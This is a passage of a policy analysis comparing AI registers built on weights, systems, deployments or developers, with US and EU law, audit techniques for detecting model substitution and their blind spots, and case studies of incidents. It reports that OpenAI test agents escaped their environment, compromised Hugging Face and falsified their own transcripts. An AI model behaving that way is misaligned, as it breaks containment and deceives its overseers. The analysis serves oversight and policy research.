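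Spending seems a better test than revenue because it is closer to the activity that causes concern, and a company has to spend the money before it can have the model. Spending takes more work to verify than revenue, which accountants already report, because a firm with many other products has to decide which salaries and servers belong to AI research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss mixed designs. One would regulate the whole company if it has trained a model with 10^26 operations or at least $100 million of compute. Another would cover only developers that have both a model above the threshold and a certain level of spending. They think such a law could be a sensible intermediate step, though it would bring back some of the difficulties of counting compute. New York's law is structured much like the second design, with revenue in place of spending.

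Those difficulties are less serious when the compute count is used only to select companies. Firm A needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer. If it has one at 3 × 10^26, nobody has to settle whether another model, at 9 × 10^25 plus some disputed synthetic data, also exceeds the threshold.

### Smaller firms, modifiers and affiliates

Ball and Ramakrishnan take seriously the objection that a register of big companies will miss dangerous models built by small ones. This problem could grow quickly. If the cost of reaching a given capability halved every year, a model that cost $1 billion in 2027 would cost $125 million in 2030. A developer could then build it without coming near the $1 billion trigger.

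They reply that the most advanced developers would still need special attention, because their models would pose new risks or more severe versions of familiar ones. They think legislators could write another company-based law for smaller firms whose models could, for example, help with biological weapons, if the number of such firms were manageable. But they doubt it would stay manageable for long. Strict controls on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

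That reply is fair for frontier regulation, but it doesn't help someone who wants a register to cover every model capable of serious harm. Lowering the spending threshold would bring in more companies without showing which had built anything dangerous, so the registrar would also need a capability test, with the difficulties that involves.

Downstream modifiers are a second gap. A fine-tuned copy of Firm A's model is still a frontier model in New York, because the original training counts towards its total. But on the most natural reading of a clumsy definition, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to cross the threshold. If Reseller B spends 5 × 10^25 operations on changing Firm A's model, it passes the EU's one-third line and becomes a provider there. In New York it has used only half the necessary computing, so it has no duty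 to register, however large its revenue.

Companies might also try to stay out of the register by spreading their research spending over several subsidiaries so that none reaches the trigger, a scenario Ball and Ramakrishnan consider. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks. Banking law, for instance, looks at whether companies are under common control, and courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that attempts at evasion would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier.

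New York already adds a developer's revenue to that of its *affiliates*, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. If a supermarket group with $20 billion in revenue bought Lab D, Lab D would become a large frontier developer even though it still had nothing to sell. If a cloud company bought 30% of Lab D without gaining control, the cloud company's revenue would not count. The legislature did not define "control", so DIGIT may have to decide whether a large investor with board seats has it.

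A joint project can produce a frontier model without either partner using 10^26 operations. Suppose one company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and its partner adds reinforcement learning worth 4 × 10^25. The law's definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and any group of people or organisations "acting in concert", so the two partners together could be one frontier developer. The law doesn't specify which of them should file. Accredited colleges and universities in New York are exempt from the law when they do academic research on AI models, as is the state's Empire AI consortium.

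A developer's entry lists the names it trades under, but not its affiliates. If Firm A trains the models and a sister company sells the chat assistant, an official who knows only the sister company's name might search DIGIT's list and find nothing. A private company's list of owners would at least reveal a common parent. Adding the affiliates that operate the developer's models to the entry would be a small change and would save investigators some time.

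### Weights that leave the developer

The hardest cases for a register of developers arise when a model is separated from the company that trained it, and the simplest of these is a sale. Suppose Firm A sells a set of frontier weights to Buyer E, a large insurer that has never trained a model. Firm A has to renew its disclosure statement because ownership has changed. Buyer E now controls the weights, but it isn't a frontier developer under the statute's definition because it didn't train them. If Buyer E had instead bought all of Firm A, the company that trained the model would still exist and have to register.

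The legislature may not have intended this. The penalty provision in section 1428 applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, which could be read to include Buyer E. But the statute doesn't define a large frontier model, and the duty to file applies only to large frontier developers. DIGIT could clarify this in its rules. A sensible rule would require anyone who acquires frontier weights outright to file a statement and name the previous owner.

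Thieves won't register anything, whatever the unit of registration. A company-level law has an advantage only before a theft, because it can require good security and careful vetting of staff, and New York's safety frameworks must cover the protection of unreleased weights. If police found a suspicious file on a server after a theft, a register of weights that held hashes might identify it, provided the thief hadn't altered it. With a register of developers, DIGIT could only ask each registered developer whether the file was theirs. That might work quite well with ten developers, as long as all of them answered honestly and the model came from one of them.

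Weights that a developer releases openly can outlast the company. Suppose a developer registers in January 2027, publishes its weights in March and goes out of business in 2028. Its statement expires in January 2029, and its three contacts may have left long before. Thousands of other people may still have the files, but none of them is the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss this case, and come closest to it in their concession about dangerous capabilities that spread beyond the frontier.

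A registrar could prepare for a developer closing down by keeping expired entries and asking every developer of open weights to name a successor to hold the documentation. The successor couldn't recall the weights, but could tell investigators how the developer had trained and tested the model. Without a separate entry for the model, though, the record would be under the name of a company that no longer exists, and someone who had only the weights might not know to look there.

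### California, Illinois and Congress

Other US frontier laws also put their main duties on developers. California's SB 53 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's act. The two states require identical safety frameworks and release reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The main difference for registration is that California has no equivalent of section 1428, so its officials receive developers' reports without first compiling a list of the companies that should send them.

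Chip Dispatch reports that Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, with requirements similar to those of the other two states plus independent audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and approves of their emphasis on transparency, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a similar reason for choosing companies, but a state can just as easily require transparency about models.

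In the summer of 2026, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill in Congress that combines two units, developers and systems. According to Lieu's office, which Spangler quotes, "covered developers" would have to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or completely shut down a "covered AI system". The duty falls on the company but concerns particular systems, so to check that Firm A complied, officials would need to know that it has a chat assistant and a coding agent, and where both run. New York's disclosure statement, with only the fields listed in the statute, would not include this information, but it would give officials three people at Firm A to ask.

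## What an auditor can check under each choice

An audit has four steps. The auditor finds the registered object, gets access to it, tests it, and confirms that users receive what the auditor tested. The last step is easy to forget, but a good test result means little if the operator gives customers something else.

How much an auditor can check at Firm A depends on the unit of registration. To compare the choices fairly, we assume that every register holds a good version of its entry, including the hashes that most of the laws and proposals leave out.

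### Four audits of Firm A

With a register of weights, the auditor asks Firm A for the file behind an entry and calculates its hash. If the hash matches the one in the register, the file is identical to the registered one. The auditor can then run the bare model on Firm A's computers and fine-tune it to see how easily somebody could remove its refusals. This is the best way to learn what the model can do. But the auditor learns nothing about the chat assistant's filters, and a matching hash for a stored file doesn't show that Firm A's servers are running that file.

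With a register of systems, the auditor asks Firm A to set up the assistant with the prompt, tools, filters and settings listed in its entry, then tests it. If the assistant complies with 20 of 1,000 requests for dangerous help, the rate is 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. This result is closer to what the public could get than any test of the weights alone, because the setup around a model can change its results as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3. But Firm A built this copy for the audit and could have given it a stricter filter than its customers have.

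A register of deployments lets an auditor make spot checks. The auditor can open an ordinary account at Reseller C, without telling anyone, and question the service that customers use. But the interface only shows answers. Hadfield gives the example of a chatbot that might encourage self-harm. An auditor can send it prompts on the subject, but can't find out how often real users send similar ones, or how far the chatbot's behaviour depends on filters. If the model is proprietary, the auditor will also find it difficult to tell whether the company changed it after the test, or which model a particular prompt went to. China's paired test accounts, with and without moderation, would help the auditor see what the filters do, but not detect later changes or rerouting. Firm A's internal coding agent has no public accounts, so the auditor would need Firm A's cooperation to test it.

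With a register of developers, the auditor visits Firm A, interviews staff and reads records to find out who approved a release, whether the safety tests came first, and who can copy the weights. The auditor could also pick five of the year's 52 fine-tunes at random and ask how Firm A decided that each change wasn't substantial. Firm A supplies the list of models, so the auditor needs a way to check that it is complete, and data-centre records would be a good one. If 20,000 chips were busy for 90 days and no model on the list accounts for them, Firm A would need to explain the discrepancy. But an auditor could do all this without sending the assistant a message, and might never look at Resellers B and C.

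### Is the service running the model it names?

Reseller C could save money by swapping in a smaller or more heavily quantised model. A swap can also have an innocent reason. A busy operator may send some requests to a variant with spare capacity, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They tested methods an outsider could use to detect a substitution, and the simple ones did badly.

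An auditor who asks a model what it is learns at most its family and developer. When Cai and colleagues asked models about their size or precision, they got the right answer less than 5% of the time. An operator can change even the name a model gives with one line in the system prompt. Benchmarks don't separate close copies either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. An operator could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

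Comparing answers word for word fails in the opposite way, by making honest operators look guilty. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with every model set to pick the most likely next token. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and how graphics chips do arithmetic.

They also trained classifiers to recognise a model by its style. Earlier researchers had used this method to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series with about 80%. The new classifiers told a model from its quantised copy with around 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance.

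A more careful approach compares two whole sets of answers. The auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. For any two answers, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token, and then calculates a quantity called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

MMD² = average matches within the service's set + average matches within the trusted set − 2 × average matches between the sets

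If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and the result is near zero. To see how large a value could arise by chance, the auditor mixes the answers, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times.

In Cai and colleagues' experiments, this test rarely detected that a smaller model had been replaced entirely by its quantised copy. It did better with 70-billion-weight models, until the operator mixed in answers from the real model. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy and the rest from the real model, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. This is because MMD² shrinks to r² times its full value when a share r of the answers comes from the substitute, so a 20% share leaves only 4% of the signal.

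*Log probabilities*, the model's own figures for how likely each token was, are much more revealing, and even quantisation changes them noticeably. To use them, the auditor needs a reference copy of the model and has to allow for small differences between chips and software. The operator also has to provide them, and four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues compared in March 2025 did not. A registrar could reasonably make access to log probabilities, at least for auditors, a condition of registration. Auditors should use accounts that look like everyone else's, since an operator who recognised them could give them the real model and other users a different one.

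### A newer test and its blind spots

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only ordinary text and handles partial substitution much better. The test is based on the idea that an honest operator's settings affect all the answers a little, while a substitute model writes some answers that the real model would be very unlikely to write.

The auditor sends 200 different prompts and runs each answer through a local copy of the claimed model. This gives the *surprisal* of every token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has 6.9. Each answer then gets a score:

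z = (total surprisal − total expected surprisal) ÷ √(total variance)

The score uses the surprisal and variance expected of text that the model wrote itself, so a normal answer scores near zero. Operators can change a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. For ordinary user requests, the limit was five out of 200, and the auditor would flag the service at six.

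Mei and colleagues set the limits by running the real models with many settings that honest operators use, such as penalties for repetition. When they left the penalties out of one calibration, the test flagged the developer's own service 27% of the time. When they included them, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 ordinary services, and far lower at most of them. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

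The results below are for services that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, but answered 10% of ordinary user requests with something else.

| Substitute | Caught with 200 requests | Caught with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 69% | 93% |
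| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same release on different hosts, so how easily an auditor can catch a substitute depends partly on who runs the release. The failure is also a problem for a register, because an operator that forgets to update some of its servers would serve this kind of mixture.

Rare substitutions are even harder to detect. If Reseller C reroutes 1% of its requests, about two of the auditor's 200 will reach the other model, which is below the limit of five. A random sample can also miss a service that switches models only on certain subjects, as Anthropic's Fable 5 does openly with some hacking and biology questions. An auditor who suspects this should write prompts on those subjects instead.

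Reseller C's quantised copy would pass the test. Mei and colleagues deliberately included some quantised versions among the honest settings, and even services that stored each weight in only four bits passed when answers were short. The test is therefore adequate if the register treats a quantised copy as the same model, but the auditor needs another method if the copy should have its own entry.

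The test can also react to something other than the weights. One service that openly adds its own system prompt was flagged in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. This is a false alarm if the register covers weights, but it could be useful if the register covers systems, because the prompt is part of the system.

Finally, the auditor must have the claimed model's weights. Anyone can download Qwen's, but Firm A's are secret, and the scoring can't be done with only the hash in a register. Firm A could run the scoring itself when the suspect is Reseller C, but when the suspect is Firm A, an independent auditor would have to run it inside the company. A flag should lead to a request for server logs before any penalty, because at the worst false-alarm rate that Mei and colleagues found, an honest service checked weekly would fail three or four times a year.

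### What a commitment or a sealed chip would add

A developer makes a *cryptographic commitment* to its weights by filing a hash of them before any dispute arises. It can't later pass off a different file as the original, because the hashes wouldn't match. Reseller C's quantised copy, a hard case for the statistical tests, would fail this comparison at once. McKernon and colleagues' family register, which requires only a name for each version, would therefore need a hash for each one too. But the auditor needs the file to check it against the hash, and still can't tell which file a remote server has loaded.

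*Attested hardware* is meant to deal with that. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the server's owner can't secretly read or alter. The hardware records a hash of the software in this area, the software can record a hash of the weights it loads, and the chip signs the result with a key from its manufacturer. An auditor compares this signed statement with the register. Cai and colleagues note that the auditor must then trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator, and that somebody has to supply the correct hashes. They also want the software that runs the model to be open source, so others can check what it does.

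The slowdown from the protection seems tolerable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3% and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, so the slowdown could be different. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would show mathematically that an answer came from the committed weights without revealing them, still take a great deal of computation for large models.

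An attestation covers only what is inside the sealed area. If Reseller C adds its system prompt or filters answers on another machine, it could change either one without changing the signed statement. Reseller C could also keep one attested server to show auditors and send most customers to other servers. To rule this out, the sealed area would have to sign each answer, or the customer's encrypted connection would have to end inside it.

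In a register of weights, attestation can show that the server is running the registered file. A register of systems would also need the prompt, filters and tool permissions to be inside the sealed area, and every edit to them would produce a new hash to file. Attestation would be particularly useful in a register of deployments. If Reseller C kept its signed statements, officials could look up which weights were loaded on 2 March, before it switched to the quantised copy. A register of developers has no hash to compare with the signed statement, but an auditor could use one from Firm A's own records if they include it.

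### Illinois audits the company

Two audit regimes now taking shape in the US do not rely on this technology. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It creates a register of large frontier developers much like New York's, except that developers renew their entries every year. From 1 January 2028, each developer must also hire an independent auditor annually. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, says no other AI law in the US requires third-party audits. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

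The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Firm A can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they will make it harder for an auditor to defend a critical finding a year later.

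The auditor checks whether Firm A has substantially complied with one section of the act, which covers the same safety framework, release reports and summaries about internal use as New York's law. The auditor also examines Firm A's internal controls and explains any material departures from the rules.

The NYU Stern Center calls this relatively modest, because the auditor doesn't have to evaluate the model's capabilities or decide whether its safeguards are good enough. What the auditor can check also depends on how Firm A writes its framework. The auditor can ask for dated results if Firm A promises to test every new version for hacking ability before release, but has nothing to check if Firm A says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

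The same section's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk leaves one opening for a more ambitious audit, because some of these statements would be hard to judge without testing the model. But the act doesn't require the auditor to run any tests, and it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The audit duty doesn't cover the section that contains the register, so an auditor could sign off on Firm A without looking at its register entry. Incident reporting is in yet another section, although the framework must at least explain how Firm A responds to incidents. Adding the register to the audit would add little work, since an auditor who already has access to the company could check the entry's names, owners and contacts in an hour or two.

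The state may not see the full findings either. Firm A publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Firm A must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But the act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one.

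*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, defends the general approach behind these acts. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. That is reasonable while the science is unsettled. In Illinois, however, auditors chosen and paid by the companies do much of the verifying, and officials will have trouble judging the quality of that work from a redacted report.

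### Washington looks at the model before release

The federal government uses the model as its unit. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a framework in August 2026 under which companies voluntarily submit advanced models for tests of their hacking abilities. The underlying order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before public release, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News). Government testers can use a preview to measure what a model does, which Illinois auditors are not required to do.

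It is hard to be more precise because the White House announced the final framework without releasing the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what counts as a bad result, whether officials test a model with or without its filters, or whether anyone compares the preview with the version that goes on sale.

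A company can decline a review, and the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Testing before release is especially valuable for open models, because a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. The exemption does spare small developers some work, and cheap models are usually less capable. Stan writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that open-source developers were largely left out when the administration previewed the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wants it published.

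The government's independence is also in doubt. Staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although the centre is supposed to be an independent division. An outsider who could read the test methods would rely less on the testers' independence.

Suppose Firm A submits its fine-tuned weights in May, the testers find nothing alarming, and Firm A releases the model in June. By September it has fine-tuned the model a dozen more times, and Reseller C is serving a quantised copy. The test result may still be a good guide to the released model and these later versions, but the testers can't conclude that from the weights they tested. They could at least record a hash of those weights and have Firm A confirm, on the day of release, that the public version is the same file.

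Outside auditors may soon be able to make that comparison. AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before the duty in Illinois begins, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If the auditors' monitoring includes access to the servers, they could compare the hash of the model the government tested with the hash of the one customers are using.

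## Tracing an incident to a registered entry

An investigator has to work back from a harmful event to an entry in the register, often with little evidence, whereas an auditor starts from the entry and checks the model behind it. Suppose a user of Reseller C's assistant complains about dangerous medical advice it gave on 2 March and attaches the chat log. In a register of deployments, an official can look up the service, find Reseller C, and see that it was still running the fine-tuned weights that day. A register of developers leads the official to Firm A only if the log shows who made the model.

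The official will also want to know why the assistant gave bad advice in March if it hadn't in February, which usually means finding out what changed. A register can help only if it records the thing that changed. An AI service can change in several places, and three failures from 2025 each had a cause in a different place.

### New weights, new instructions and faulty servers

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The cause was new post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It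 believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update changed the model's weights but not its name. OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and didn't proactively announce it. Most of the rules for changed models described earlier would have missed it. Under the EU's lifecycle rule, it was still the same model. McKernon and colleagues' family rule requires only the name of a minor new version, and this one had no new name. A developer that thought an update was subtle would be unlikely to call the model "substantially modified". Even a rule based on test scores would probably have failed, because OpenAI's evaluations before launch looked good and none of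 them tracked sycophancy. Only a rule that counts any further training, or any changed file, as a change would have caught the update.

The date would also have mattered, because within five days a user could have got the old weights, the new weights with the old prompt, or the new weights with the edited prompt. On 28 April some users were already back on the old weights and others were not, so an official with a complaint from that day would have needed OpenAI's logs to tell which weights the user had.

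xAI's chatbot Grok failed twice that year because of its instructions. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, says that the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It didn't name the person or reveal the exact wording.

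The second failure began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when an update to code upstream of the bot brought back old instructions, including one for Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible, removed the old code and published the new prompt. The cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to a company statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*.

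A hash of Grok's weights would therefore not have helped in July, and presumably not in May. A hash of the prompt could have revealed both changes, but only if software filed it automatically, since a person who has just bypassed a review won't report the edit to a government. It would also have to cover all the text that reaches the model. The July instructions came in through other code, so a hash of the bot's main prompt might have stayed the same.

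Anthropic's failure was in a third place. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's status page for the incident, describes two bugs. One degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August. The other affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. Detailed user reports helped the company isolate the bugs, and it fixed both.

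A bug that spoils only some of a model's answers is probably in the software or machines that run it, because changed weights would normally affect every request. An official who compared hashes would have found no change in the weights. If a user complained about an answer from Sonnet 4 on 1 September, either bug could have been responsible, or neither, since models also make mistakes when everything is working. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know which servers handled the request and what software they were running. That is too much detail for a government register, but the law could require operators to keep it in their logs for a few months.

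The table assumes that each register holds a good version of its entry, including hashes.

| Failure | Weights | System | Deployment | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025: further training | Shown, if every changed file counts | Shown | Shown, with dates | Not shown |
| Grok, May 2025: edited prompt | Not shown | Shown, if software files the change | Shown on the same condition, with the time | Not shown |
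| Grok, July 2025: old instructions restored | Not shown | Shown, if the hash covers all instructions | Shown on the same condition, with the time | Not shown |
| Claude, August and September 2025: serving bugs | Not shown | Not shown | Shown only in the operator's request logs | Not shown |

The last column slightly understates the usefulness of registers of developers. In all four cases the company found the cause itself, so an official with a contact there could have asked. But the official would have had to trust the answer, because everything known about these causes comes from the companies. A dated record that the companies couldn't rewrite would have let somebody check, for example, that Grok's prompt changed at 3:15 on 14 May.

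### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability when, without being told to, they got out of their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew where the attack had come from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that autonomous agents were behind them, but not which model the agents were using. The company suggested it might be a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions, but neither was right.

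OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack and reconstructed much of it, but no one could name a model until OpenAI came forward.

An unreleased internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face incident, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public during the incident, also took part. OpenAI (2026) first called the internal model a "pre-release model", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release. In late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it "Internal Model 1". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, calls it the "Highly Persistent Internal Model". A careful reader can work out that these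 are all the same model, but if an unnamed "research model" at OpenAI caused another incident in December, an official couldn't tell from these descriptions whether it was the same one.

### What each register would have held on 11 July

The models got into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July. No US state had a working register of frontier developers by then, since New York didn't open its portal until November. But we can still ask what each kind of register would have contained.

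A register of weights would have had an entry for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two days earlier, but probably none for the internal model, because McKernon and colleagues' design covers models only when they are about to reach the public. Including unreleased weights would fix this, but the register would also have needed a hash of the particular version in the test, because OpenAI had started the model's reinforcement learning only in May or June. Hugging Face still couldn't have used the hash, because it had a record of what the agents did but no copy of the weights. After OpenAI had quarantined the weights, an official could have used the hash to confirm that the company had kept the right version.

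A register of systems would have had an entry for ChatGPT running Sol, with its usual prompt and filters. OpenAI had left many of these protections out of the test to find out the most the models could do. The company later built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this kind of test, and found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal prompt and harness can reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. With a reduction that large, a model that did it in 2% of attempts without the prompt and harness would do it in fewer than one in 5,000 with them. The entry would therefore have been badly misleading about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though it described ChatGPT accurately. An entry for the test setup would have been far better, but none of the laws or proposals described so far would require one.

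The test may not count as a deployment, because it had an operator but no ordinary users, so even a register that covered internal use could have left it out. That seems a mistake for tests of dangerous abilities, in which a company removes safeguards on purpose. A useful entry could list the models, the safeguards that are off, the networks the models may reach and the person who can stop the run. OpenAI has since adopted clearer rules about who can stop a run. It also admits that an internal team noticed warning signs in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were.

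A register of developers would have listed OpenAI's name and contacts. Hugging Face had no particular reason to suspect OpenAI, but on 16 July an official could have asked every company on the list whether any of its models had been involved. With about ten companies, this would have been quick, and it is probably the most that any of the four registers could have done for Hugging Face that week. But OpenAI would have had to reply that it didn't know, because its alert was still three days away.

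The identifiers for single instances that Chan and colleagues propose would probably not have helped, because OpenAI would have had little reason to attach them to agents that were supposed to stay inside an isolated test.

### A European definition written for systems

OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* shows that it is far from clear whether European law required this.

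Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents.) But the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, which it distinguishes from models. Legislators wrote the definition when the Act covered only systems, and didn't adapt it when they added the rules for models after the release of ChatGPT. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

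- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure in the legal sense, nobody was hurt, and no public evidence suggests a serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is harm to property, which lawyers seem to read as physical property, at least for systems. On that reading, an agent could cause a serious incident by wrecking a factory robot, but perhaps not by copying a company's entire database.

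The European Commission has tried to fix this through its guidelines, which extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, has similar wording. That wording could cover only attacks on the model, such as the theft of its weights. LawAI points out that the guidelines' examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, so the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code also requires a report if a model's involvement led to a breach. LawAI's reading is sensible, because the duty is meant to tell officials about new dangers, but neither document binds a court.

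The Act may also not cover the internal model, because it mainly covers models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to sell this one. LawAI's answer relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. Because a model needs only to have contributed indirectly, Sol could bring the incident under the Act, and any honest report would then have to describe the internal model too. But this argument works only because a public model happened to take part. If the internal model had acted alone, a company that preferred not to report could have argued that the Act didn't apply.

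LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that offensive acts by a model count as reportable incidents, and to say whether near misses do. It would extend the reporting duty to internal models when they have a foreseeable and substantial effect in the EU, though it isn't sure that the Act allows this. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as happens in aviation.

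### What California and New York would have learned

The US state laws don't have the EU's confusion between systems and models, but they set a very high bar for reporting. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. A developer has to report the theft of its weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if somebody is killed or injured. The third covers catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

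The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The July incident would have to meet all three elements of that category.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The case is stronger now because LawAI reports that some agents falsified their own transcripts.

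The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not looking for an attack on a real company, so this requirement is probably met.

Finally, the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. An official could reply that OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. But a company deciding whether to report wouldn't yet have made those statements, and a developer that wants to avoid a report can always decide that the risk isn't material.

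A second gap concerns which models are covered. In California, a developer must report only incidents that involve a frontier model, one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's reports also concern frontier models. LawAI says that public data don't settle whether the internal model crossed that line. OpenAI describes it as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which isn't precise enough to tell. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with a trillion weights takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens and 1.08 × 10^26 to train on 18 trillion. Most people would call the two resulting models comparable in scale, but only the second is a frontier model. If GPT-5.6 Sol is above the line, its part in the incident might be enough to trigger the duty to report, as in the EU, though the incident would still have to fit one of the four categories.

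Even a company that accepts the duty has to say very little. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovery to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Freshfields, a law firm. New York allows only 72 hours. LawAI lists what California requires in the report:

- the date of the incident;
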